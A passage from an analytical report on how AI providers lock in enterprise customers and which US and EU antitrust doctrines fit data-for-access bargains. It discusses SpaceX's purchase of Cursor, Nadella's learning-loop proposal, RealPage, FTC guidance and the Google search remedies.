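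Large companies appear more likely to use several providers. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's biggest companies and found that 44% used Anthropic's models by December 2025, often alongside OpenAI's, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. OpenAI still received 56% of their spending on models. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's survey puts a company it has backed in the lead. But the two surveys also measure different things, and a firm can use Anthropic's models for many small tasks while spending most of its model budget with OpenAI.

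Buying from two providers helps a firm bargain over new work. It helps less with a claims agent that already runs on one of them, unless the firm has also tested the agent on the other.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

Firms can also reach several providers through one tool, but that tool may not stay neutral among them. Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The sale closed on 14 August, and from then to the end of September Cursor brought in $608 million, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

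PitchBook (2026) judged that SpaceX was paying for Cursor's own model, its access to developers and the loop in which their use improves the product. But SpaceX was already benefiting from that loop before it owned Cursor. The two companies announced a model-training partnership in April, and Cursor users' work went into training Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published two days before the sale closed, discloses further training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data". SpaceX needed only a contract to get the data, but the purchase gave it lasting control over the supply and the power to decide which models the tool favours and whether competitors can license the same records.

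Cursor's published data terms hardly changed. Under the version dated 3 September 2026, archived by the service ConductAtlas, Cursor does not train on a customer's data if a setting called Privacy Mode is on. If it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editing actions "to improve our AI features and train our models". The same sentence was in Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* in June, when Cursor was an independent company. A developer who accepted it then and has left Privacy Mode off now supplies data to a subsidiary of a leading model developer.

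Cursor's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with a company that controls Cursor, which may use the data in line with the policy. In late November the policy still named Anysphere, Cursor's original company, rather than SpaceX. The policy does not cover accounts that employers provide. Each employer's own agreement covers those, so a firm that signed before August needs to check whether its contract limits sharing with a new owner.

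ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes that by 29 August Cursor had removed wording about how it processes and keeps customers' code. The practice may not have changed, but customers have fewer written commitments to hold the company to. Deletion can also be hard to check. Axios reports that in one test that July, SpaceX's own coding tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceX promised to delete the data, but it was unclear how customers could verify this.

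Firms that buy Grok directly get a different promise. SpaceXSI agrees not to train on their inputs and outputs, "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". The exception is broad because SpaceXSI writes the disclosures.

The purchase also put customers' access to other models at risk. Cursor sends every request through its own servers, even when a developer pays another provider directly, so a SpaceX subsidiary now handles rivals' answers as well as its own. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, and it withheld future models in the meantime. It used a clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership, saying it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. That date passed without a cutoff. OpenAI's models remain available for now, with no new end date announced, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX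 rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Models from Anthropic and Google still work in the terminal tool.

If the cutoff happens, a dispute between two suppliers will force developers who rely on OpenAI's models in Cursor to change either their model or their tool.

### Owning the learning loop

Microsoft's Satya Nadella proposed a way for firms to avoid this kind of dependence in a post on X on 14 June 2026. He said each company should build what he calls a learning loop around whatever model it uses. *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model* (Waters, 2026) lists the parts, which include private tests tied to business results, reinforcement learning environments built from the firm's own traces, and searchable stores of what the firm knows. The firm could then replace the "generalist" model and keep the "company veteran" expertise. Nadella also warned that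 society would not tolerate a few models capturing most of the value of AI.

For the insurer, this means keeping its test cases, its adjusters' corrections and the software that connects the agent to its claims system. If that cut the cost of switching providers from $300,000 to $60,000, the provider could charge only $20,000 a year more than an equally good rival. A real firm would save less if much of its loop consisted of outputs it isn't allowed to train on.

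Sofi agrees that firms should be able to change models but argues that Nadella's plan shifts their dependence to the cloud, where Microsoft is strongest. When customers can swap one model for another, model providers lose the power to charge high prices. But customers still need computing power, storage and tools for training and running models, which Microsoft sells through Azure, its cloud business. Sofi compares this with Microsoft's early licensing of the MS-DOS operating system to every computer maker that wanted it. The machines became cheap and interchangeable, and much of the profit went to Microsoft.

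Microsoft's catalogue, Foundry, offers more than 11,000 models from many companies, but customers use them through Azure's tools and billing. Nadella's description of the plan fits Sofi's reading. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he says he wants to build "a multi-tenant learning system", meaning one system that serves many companies, each with its own loop.

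The cloud market is concentrated, and its shares move slowly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 61% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In the last quarter of 2025 they had 28%, 21% and 14% respectively. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, also using Synergy data, gives them a combined 67% of a $143 billion market in the second quarter of 2026. That would be a sharp jump, so part of it may come from a difference in what the figures cover. Over the year to that quarter, Amazon lost two points and Google gained two. By contrast, OpenAI's share of AI model usage by businesses fell by 25 points in about a year and a half.

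Britain's competition regulator found after a two-year investigation that technical barriers, software licensing and charges for moving data out lock cloud customers in. Regulators in Britain and the European Union have begun to act on these problems. Market shares that change slowly don't prove that customers feel trapped, since a firm may be content with its cloud provider.

Sofi's objection is strongest for a firm that builds its loop entirely from one cloud's proprietary services. Many firms already run their claims or sales systems on a cloud, so the loop deepens an existing dependence. They can also build it on any of the large clouds or on their own machines. Sofi still thinks Nadella's advice is worth taking. He would also have firms keep data and tests in portable formats, limit their use of services that only one cloud offers, and keep a second cloud in use where practical.

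### If providers stopped training on customer data

A ban on training with customer data would leave most of these ties in place. If the insurer switched providers, it would still have to rebuild its agent, meet its spending commitments and give up its discount. Clauses against training on outputs would still apply, and the cloud would be no easier to leave. Memory would still tie customers to a provider, because it doesn't depend on training. But a strict ban would end private fine-tuning, which would remove one reason to stay.

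How much a ban would weaken the provider's hold depends on how much its agent gains from other customers' data. If that gain is worth $25,000 a year to the insurer, the provider can charge $125,000 more than its rival, and a ban would remove a fifth of that difference. If the gain is worth $300,000, a ban would remove three-quarters of the difference. For common tasks, the evidence from search engines and Cursor's modest gains from live training point towards the smaller figure. Nobody has measured the gain for rare and difficult claims.

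The business market gives some idea of what a ban would do. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. GitHub trains on data from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant but exempts the Business and Enterprise plans. Buyers have still concentrated on a few providers. Data from individual subscribers may have helped those providers, especially in coding, so this is an imperfect test. But it suggests that a firm worried about dependence should negotiate over exit terms and portable records as hard as over training.

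SpaceX would lose more than most providers under a ban, because it has paid for Cursor, a tool whose users' work helps train its models. It would lose that data but keep Cursor's customers and revenue, the servers that handle customers' requests, and its say over which models customers see first.

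## Which antitrust rules fit these bargains

No competition statute mentions exchanging company data for AI access. Anyone who challenges such a bargain has to rely on doctrines that courts developed in disputes over products and services such as hospital care, coal and packaging machines.

A hypothetical deal shows how these rules apply. A provider sells a claims agent to insurers for $200,000 a year, or $100,000 if the insurer lets the provider train its general model on traces of the insurer's claims work. The insurer may also give those traces to other providers and use their agents. Serving each insurer costs the provider $120,000 a year.

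In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 bans monopolisation. Articles 101 and 102 of the European Union's (EU) main economic treaty set similar rules. These laws protect competition rather than individual firms, so an insurer that regrets giving up its traces for too little has no claim on that ground alone. Except for the worst practices, such as price-fixing, whoever challenges a deal must show that it harms competition, for example through higher prices or less choice.

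### Making data a condition of the discount

Tying means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. The US Supreme Court set out the main test in *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans required its surgery patients to use one firm of anaesthetists, and Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist it had turned away, sued. The Court treated surgery and anaesthesia as separate products because there was separate demand for each. But Hyde lost because the Court found that the hospital lacked the power to force the combination on patients, since 70% of those living in the area went to other hospitals.

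By that test, AI access and training data are separate products. Many firms buy AI tools without allowing training, and Google bought Spirit's records without selling Spirit a tool. But the insurer supplies the traces instead of buying them, so the closer doctrine is reciprocal dealing, in which a company uses its power in one market to make its trading partners do business with it in another.

The leading case is *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965). Consolidated, a large food company, bought Gentry, which made dried onion and garlic, and then pressed the food processors that supplied Consolidated to buy from Gentry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called this sort of pressure "an irrelevant and alien factor" in the choice between products and ordered Consolidated to sell Gentry. The Supreme Court upheld the order.

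Rival onion makers suffered because a processor that bought Gentry's onions did not need theirs. The insurer, however, can give a second provider the same traces, so the half-price offer takes much less away from rival providers.

A claim against the provider would probably fail on market power as well. Menlo Ventures estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic led the business market for models with 32% of usage, about the same as the hospital's share of local patients. But in Andreessen Horowitz's survey, OpenAI received 56% of large companies' spending on models, so the result could depend on how a court defines the market.

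The insurer can also refuse to share its data and pay $200,000, but that is a real choice only if the full price is genuine. If the agent cost $100,000 before the provider introduced the offer, the "discount" is a $100,000 penalty for refusing. A court could check whether the price rose when the offer began and how many customers pay the full price.

### Proving an agreement and an injury

Publishers have already tried to use reciprocal dealing against Google. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued in September 2025. It complained that Google made search traffic conditional on publishers supplying snippets for search results, articles for training its Gemini models and material for its AI-written summaries, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amit Mehta, the federal judge who also decided the US government's search case against Google, ruled against Penske in autumn 2026,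 together with the education company Chegg, as Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*

Mehta found that the publishers had not pleaded any agreement in which Google promised them a specific amount of traffic. "An expectation is not an agreement", he wrote (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit*). The invented deal's contract and OpenAI's terms for free tokens avoid this problem because they set out both sides of the trade. An employer whose staff hand over records through personal accounts would find an agreement much harder to prove.

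Mehta dismissed an earlier suit by two owners of local newspapers on 20 March 2026, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in that case explains who may sue. The newspapers argued that they supplied content to Google's search engine, but Mehta found that their losses arose in publishing, while the alleged harm to competition was in search. He also rejected their claim that they were buying search traffic, partly because they could not be selling content for that traffic and buying the traffic at the same time.

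The insurer is in a better position because it pays $100,000 in cash, which clearly makes it a customer in the market for agents. It could sue over higher prices or worse agents. If it complained that rival insurers had learned to settle claims as well as it does, the injury would be in the insurance market, and Mehta's reasoning would probably defeat the claim. A small provider that could not get enough data to compete might have the strongest case.

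One allegation in the newspapers' suit closely resembles a data-for-access bargain. To use tools such as Google Search Console, which help publishers attract search traffic, the newspapers allegedly had to grant Google a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, sublicensable, royalty-free, and non-exclusive license" to the content they submitted. The Courier-Herald column *Publishers lose Google case, for now* expresses surprise that this argument failed, and explains that Mehta saw no explicit agreement requiring publishers to buy another product from Google.

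The newspapers had also weakened their argument by changing their claim. Their complaint named content for republishing and AI training as the tied product, but their later brief named Google's AI summaries, and Mehta did not allow the change. The case therefore gives little guidance on a contract that openly exchanges training data for a discount.

### Keeping records from rivals

Exclusive dealing becomes illegal when it closes off too much of a market. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), a Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier backed out, arguing that the contract was illegal. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the contract covered less than 1% of the coal that producers in the relevant region could sell.

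The insurer in the invented deal can share its traces with anyone, so the deal doesn't keep them from other AI developers. Even an exclusive deal with one firm would do little to limit competitors' access to similar data. Google's contract stopped Spirit from selling the same records to anyone else, but other airlines still have emails and maintenance tickets. In 2001, the federal appeals court in the *Microsoft* case noted that plaintiffs usually have to show that exclusive contracts cover roughly 40% to 50% of the market.

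Suppose the provider signed exclusive deals with 40 of 100 insurers and ordinary ones with the rest. If each insurer has 100 files on a type of injury, the provider can train on 10,000 files and a rival on 6,000. On the learning curve used earlier, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, their avoidable errors are 1% and 1.3%. A contract network big enough to worry a court would give the provider a lead of only 0.3 percentage points on that type of claim, though the lead would be larger on rare types.

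Google's search deals were more restrictive than these data bargains. Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had abused its dominance by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine on their devices (Fortune, 2025). A browser normally has one default engine, so each deal kept every rival out of that position, whereas an insurer can give its traces to five AI providers.

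But other clauses can make a non-exclusive deal partly exclusive. Traces include the agent's drafts, so SpaceXSI's ban on training with Grok's outputs may stop an insurer that uses Grok from licensing its complete traces to a rival provider. The insurer could share only its adjusters' corrections, but these are of little use without the drafts. A court that looked only at the clause on data rights would miss this restriction.

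### Selling access below cost

In the United States, a predatory pricing claim must pass the two-part test in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). The price must be below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs, and the seller must have a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later by charging more than a competitive price.

The provider charges $100,000 for an agent that costs $120,000 a year to run, but it also receives the traces. Whether it loses money depends on what the traces are worth.

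| Value of the traces | Total the provider receives | Compared with its cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $20,000 below |
| $20,000 | $120,000 | Equal |
| $50,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 above |

Judging by brokers' offers to healthy firms, a year of an insurer's claims work might well be worth more than $20,000, though those offers were for multiple years of data. The provider would benefit from a high valuation.

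The source of the value matters too. Suppose the traces are worth $50,000 to the provider, with $10,000 coming from a better agent and $40,000 from keeping rivals behind. Counting the full $50,000 would let the provider justify its price with the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If only the $10,000 counts, the price is $10,000 below cost. This problem should be small in a non-exclusive deal, because rivals can get the same traces.

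*Brooke Group* is about prices that rise because rivals have left or stopped competing. If rivals still compete for new customers, the doctrine doesn't cover a provider that raises prices for customers who are locked in, even though it could easily recover its losses that way. Three years of the deal would cost the provider $60,000 per insurer if the traces were worth nothing, and the $300,000 switching cost used earlier would let it recover that within a year.

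European law is stricter with dominant companies. In *AKZO* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice presumed that a dominant company's prices are abusive if they are below its average variable cost, and in *France Télécom* (2009) it did not require proof that the company could recover its losses. The value of the traces could therefore decide a European case against a dominant company.

### Improvements that flow back to the owner

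Patent licences have long included grant-backs, terms that require the licensee to hand its own improvements to the technology back to the licensor. These are the closest older equivalent of data-for-access bargains. An insurer's traces resemble such improvements because they show the provider where its agent fails and how an expert adjuster fixes the problem.

In *Transparent-Wrap Machine Corp. v. Stokes & Smith Co.* (1947), the Supreme Court considered a licence for patents on a packaging machine that required the licensee, Stokes & Smith, to assign any patents on improvements to the machine to Transparent-Wrap. The Court refused to treat this term as illegal in itself, reasoning that a patent owner may take payment in improvements as well as in money. But it warned that many such licences could leave the original patent owner with "the fruits of invention of an entire industry".

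The half-price deal fits the Court's reasoning well, since the insurer pays partly in cash and partly in data. It is also milder, because Stokes & Smith had to give up its patents, whereas the insurer keeps its traces and can license them elsewhere. But a provider that makes the same deal with 100 insurers comes closer to what the Court warned about.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), which took effect on 1 May 2026 and runs until April 2038, exempts many technology licences from Article 101. Competing companies qualify if their combined market share is at most 20%, and companies that do not compete qualify if each has at most 30%. The exemption does not cover a clause that requires the licensee to assign its improvements, or license them exclusively, to the licensor.

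Such a clause isn't automatically illegal. An authority or court has to judge it on its own facts, and the rest of the licence keeps its exemption. A non-exclusive grant-back like the insurer's can stay within the exemption. The Commission may also suspend the exemption for particular restrictions in a market if networks of similar agreements cover more than half of it.

It is uncertain how far these rules apply to the insurer's deal. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101* (2026), published alongside the regulation, the exemption generally does not cover a licence of data alone unless the data count as one of the listed technology rights. One of these is know-how, which must be secret, useful and clearly described. Ten thousand unsorted traces might be secret and useful but not clearly described.

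The Commission will generally apply the same principles to databases protected by copyright or the EU's special database right, and will decide case by case whether the principles fit other data. Records that a firm creates as a by-product of its work may not qualify for the database right, so many traces will probably need the case-by-case assessment.

The form of the software licence also makes it unclear whether the regulation applies. The regulation covers licences for producing goods or services, but the guidelines exclude software that users accept by clicking "I agree", and they place licences for further research under separate rules. An agent that an insurer signs up for online may therefore fall outside the regulation, while one that it builds into its own claims service may be covered. The provider's use of the traces to develop its next model looks more like research, so it may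 fall under the separate rules.

Where the regulation applies, bans on training with outputs could be harder to justify than the sharing of traces. The exemption does not cover clauses that limit a party's own research and development, unless they are indispensable for keeping the licensed know-how from third parties. If the parties are competitors, such a clause removes the exemption from the whole agreement. SpaceXSI could argue that training on Grok's outputs reveals how Grok works. That argument is strong against a rival developer but weak against an insurer that trains a small letter-writing model only for its own use.

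### Learning from rivals' private data

In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents to landlords. They later added six property management companies to the case. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the landlords gave RealPage confidential data on new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. Each landlord signed its own contract with RealPage, but the department argued that together the contracts aligned rents across landlords who should have been competing.

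The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. Its "massive reservoir" of landlords' data allegedly kept out rival software companies, which could not compete unless they signed similar agreements. This allegation is very close to the worry that data-for-access bargains entrench AI providers. But the department's argument depended on the data-sharing being illegal, since rivals would have had to break the law to catch up. A provider that lawfully collects traces showing how to process a claim would not put its rivals in that position.

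RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement in November 2025, which a judge still had to approve (Fortune, 2025). Under its terms, RealPage's software generally may not use other landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. It can therefore still combine data from all its customers for training (Bisnow, *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*).

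RealPage also may not train its models on rental prices, with one exception. Its three existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models may not distinguish areas smaller than the country. It has to retrain any model that breaks these rules, so deleting the underlying records would not be enough.

The settlement is not a court ruling on what the law requires, and the department tied its terms to the facts of rental housing. But the department also relied on a broader principle, that firms should not set prices using insight drawn from competitors' private, competitively sensitive data. For an AI provider, the relevant facts are therefore what its agent learns and how customers use that information.

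An agent that learned from many insurers how to ask for a missing police report raises no problem under this principle, but one that looks up what rival insurers quoted this week and recommends a premium raises the same problem as RealPage. Claims payments are somewhere in between. If an agent learns that other insurers settle a certain neck injury for $4,000 and advises all its customers to offer that, claimants could lose the benefit of insurers competing on how much they pay. Limiting the agent to old data, as in the settlement, would reduce this danger but would not remove it if payments change slowly.

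The Commission's guidelines support a similar distinction. Competitors can break Article 101 by exchanging sensitive information through a third party, and the breach is most serious when the exchange can remove uncertainty about how a rival will change its behaviour. The guidelines allow exchanges that are necessary and proportionate for carrying out a lawful licence. A provider teaching an agent to process claims doesn't need data on insurers' planned price rises and could remove it before training.

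A general model can still pass a firm's skill on to its rivals. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, calls this a "knowledge leak" and treats it as a matter for contracts and trade secrets. Competition law offers little help because the rivals become more efficient, which normally benefits customers. In the RealPage case, by contrast, the alleged victims were renters, who are the landlords' customers.

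### Dominant companies and purchases of data

Article 102 bans dominant companies from imposing unfair terms. The main case on data is *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts without consent. The EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider a breach of data-protection law when deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position, but must cooperate with data-protection regulators.

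The court also held that users must be free to refuse data processing the service doesn't need and still use the service. If necessary, the company can charge "an appropriate fee" for an equivalent version without that processing. The provider's full-price agent looks like such an alternative. But if the traces are worth $20,000 to $50,000, a $100,000 surcharge for withholding them is hard to call appropriate.

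The comparison is imperfect because data-protection law protects people, not companies. The insurer has no such rights in its own procedures, but its claimants have rights over the medical details in the traces, and the insurer can't simply consent for them. The insurer could still argue that the contract terms are unfair to it as a business, but only if the provider is dominant. European courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and on Menlo's figures that would be hard to show for any model provider. A software vendor may be dominant in a narrower market, and a term like Atlassian's, which lets only Enterprise customers withhold metadata, would then deserve more scrutiny.

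Merger law can block an outright purchase of data. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act covers purchases of shares and assets that may substantially lessen competition, and a company's records are an asset. Companies generally have to notify the authorities in advance only of deals worth more than roughly $130 million, and the Spirit sale, at $10 million, was far below that threshold. Authorities can challenge smaller deals, but they have to learn of them first. US practice generally treats an exclusive licence as a purchase of assets, but the insurer's deal is non-exclusive.

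Purchases of whole companies get more attention. In 2020, the European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness tracker maker Fitbit only after Google promised to keep European users' health data out of its advertising for ten years. A comparable promise for SpaceX's purchase of Cursor would have kept users' coding sessions out of Grok's training, or given rival developers access to the same sessions.

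Acquisitions are hard to challenge later. The two newspaper owners also challenged Google's 2014 purchase of the AI company DeepMind, arguing that nobody could have foreseen how Google would use it to publish news summaries. Mehta dismissed that claim too, because they again lacked standing in search and had not shown that Google had monopoly power in online news.

### The case that these deals help competition

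A company can defend a deal that restricts competition by pointing to the deal's benefits. Under the US rule of reason, as the Supreme Court described it in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the challenger must first show harm. The company must then show a benefit to competition, and the challenger can answer that a less restrictive deal would have achieved the same benefit.

The most direct benefit is a sale that would not otherwise happen. Suppose the agent would save a small insurer $110,000 a year, but the provider needs at least $120,000 to cover its costs. Without the data, no price suits both. If the traces are worth $30,000 to the provider, it can charge $100,000 in cash, and each side comes out $10,000 ahead. Banning the exchange would leave the insurer without an agent and help no one else.

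Data-for-access deals also help new providers, which can use discounts to win the data they lack, as the entrant does in Hagiu and Wright's model. A general ban on these discounts would remove the entrant's main way of catching up, while the leader kept the data it already had. This is a good reason to apply stricter rules only to dominant providers, as Article 102 does.

Other insurers may also benefit if the traces improve the agent they all use. This is currently the weakest part of the defence, because a provider that relied on it in court would have to produce measurements that the industry has so far kept private or never made.

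Under European law, if an authority shows that an agreement restricts competition, the companies have to prove under Article 101(3) that it improves production or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that the deal does not eliminate competition. The half-price discount is good evidence that consumers get a fair share, if the full price is genuine. But an exclusivity clause would probably not count as indispensable, because a provider can learn just as much from an insurer's traces when rival providers are learning from them too.

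## What competition authorities and lawmakers have done

No competition authority or court appears to have ruled on a data-for-access bargain like the half-price claims agent. Regulators have dealt with related problems, such as AI companies that broke promises about customers' data and large platforms that held data rivals could not match. Their decisions, along with two European laws, suggest what an authority could do about such a bargain.

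### The Federal Trade Commission's warnings

In January 2024, FTC staff published a warning to companies that train AI models and sell other businesses access to them. The staff saw a conflict between these companies' constant need for data and their duty to protect what customers send them, which may include internal documents and data from the customers' own users. A provider might also learn things that customers never meant to reveal, such as a business's size and growth rate, which it could infer from API traffic.

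The FTC enforces bans on unfair or deceptive practices and on unfair methods of competition, and its staff thought that misusing customers' data could break both. A provider may be breaking the law if it trains on customers' data after promising not to, whether it made the promise in its terms of service, an advertisement or an online marketplace. It may also be breaking the law if it doesn't disclose how it uses data and knowing would have changed a customer's decision to buy. Taking business customers' "competitively significant information" could also count as unfair competition.

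The staff also pointed out that in earlier cases the FTC had made companies delete models and algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. That goes much further than ordering them to delete records.

A month later, FTC staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start training AI on data it has already collected from consumers and disclose the change only through a quiet, retroactive edit to its privacy policy. The FTC had applied the same principle in 2004, when it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, with changing its policy to let it share customers' data, without telling them about the change.

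Neither warning is directed at open trades. If the insurer's contract describes the traces, the training and the discount, the provider has hidden nothing and broken no promise. Atlassian and GitHub also announced their new terms. A vendor would be at greater risk if it relied on an old clause about "improving" its products to start training on records it already held. But the second warning is mostly about consumers, so it is less clear how much it protects a business customer.

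It is also unclear how firmly the FTC still holds these views. Both posts date from Lina Khan's time as chair. After Andrew Ferguson replaced her in January 2025, the agency removed four years of business guidance posts, according to WIRED, as quoted by Common Dreams. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* counts at least three deleted posts on AI. The two posts about customers' data appear to have stayed online until at least mid-2026. Proskauer, a law firm, describes Ferguson's approach as more tailored than Khan's. Staff posts never bound the agency, however, and the bans they rely on are still in force.

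The FTC is now examining some AI companies' promises. In September 2026 an official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI companies and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, marketing and privacy policies (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). This is a consumer protection investigation, so it is unlikely to test whether data deals harm competition, but it could show whether the two companies have kept their promises about data.

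### What cloud companies learn from their AI partners

The FTC has also studied AI developers' partnerships with the cloud companies that supply their computing power, as these deals resemble data-for-access bargains. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents on three partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

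By then Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The AI developers got money and discounted computing, and agreed to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. In return, the cloud companies got, to varying degrees, shares in the developers, access to their models and training methods, and confidential business information. At least one could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. Some partners also placed staff in each other's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

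At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Ordinary customers usually have no such right. One AI developer also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products. Another partly blacked-out passage mentions using "customer data and traffic" in training, but does not make clear whose customers these were.

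OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore in much the same position as the insurer. They gave a larger company valuable information in return for something they needed, and that company could use the information to compete with them. The FTC staff listed this among the areas to watch and noted that cloud companies selling many developers' models can see which ones customers use, even without a special partnership.

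The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson supported publishing the findings but objected to the part on possible consequences. He argued that a short study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and told readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He did not dispute the description of what the companies exchange. He also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies do not control AI developers to protect themselves from competition. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the report's significance is uncertain under the new administration.

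### The Google search case

The strongest action against a company's lead in data was Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling on Google's default-search deals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later summarised the ruling as finding that the deals illegally maintained Google's monopolies in general search and search text advertising. The deals left rivals with too few searches to learn from and gave Google what the California Lawyers Association calls "a massive scale advantage".

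According to Mehta's ruling, Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing would in more than 17 years. The ruling also cites a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The Cliqz experiment found that more data still helped with rare searches.

Google did not need to buy data to gain this lead, because it got the data from its users. An AI provider could gain a similar lead by paying a software company to make the provider's agent the default in office programs, under a contract that doesn't mention training. An authority that looked only for data clauses could therefore miss an agreement that brings in more records than any of those clauses.

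The government had asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser at once and perhaps its Android operating system later. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused both requests but banned exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google may still pay companies such as Apple to feature its search engine, because Mehta thought that banning the payments could harm those companies.

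Google also has to share some of its data with rivals. FGS Global, a consultancy, says this data comprises parts of Google's web index and some records linking searches and results to what users did next. Google must also let rivals show its search results and search adverts on ordinary commercial terms while they build their own systems. The remedies last six years, and a technical committee monitors whether Google complies.

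Only a "Qualified Competitor" can get the data. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, a company must meet data-security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, pose no risk to US national security, and have a credible plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising. An AI company building a search product might qualify, but a startup building claims agents would not. Mehta left out advertising data, so rivals have to learn for themselves which adverts work.

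Critics consider the remedy too weak. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that it does not address the payments at the centre of the case. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, makes a similar complaint about this case and a separate one on advertising technology, in which another judge refused to break up Google. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

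Allcott and colleagues estimate that sharing Google's click data would barely change Bing's market share, which supports the critics' focus on defaults. But Judge Mehta had a reason for restraint. He noted, in a passage quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*, that investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that threaten traditional search.

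Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the finding overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a decision is unlikely before 2027.

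The parties also disagree about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told Mehta's court that the government is demanding more than the order requires.

### European limits on using customers' data

European authorities have paid more attention to how platforms use the data that their business customers can't avoid giving them. Independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace compete with Amazon's own shop, but Amazon can see their orders, revenues and stock. In 2020 the European Commission objected that Amazon used this information to decide what to sell and at what price, and so avoided some of the normal risks of retailing.

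In December 2022, Amazon settled the case by promising not to use non-public data about sellers' activity in its competing retail business. The promise lasts five years and covers automated systems as well as employees. The Commission did not find that Amazon had broken the law.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, also adopted in 2022, made this idea a general rule for gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the Commission designates. Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using its business users' non-public data to compete with them. Article 5(2), which protects only individuals, bars it from combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services unless the person agrees.

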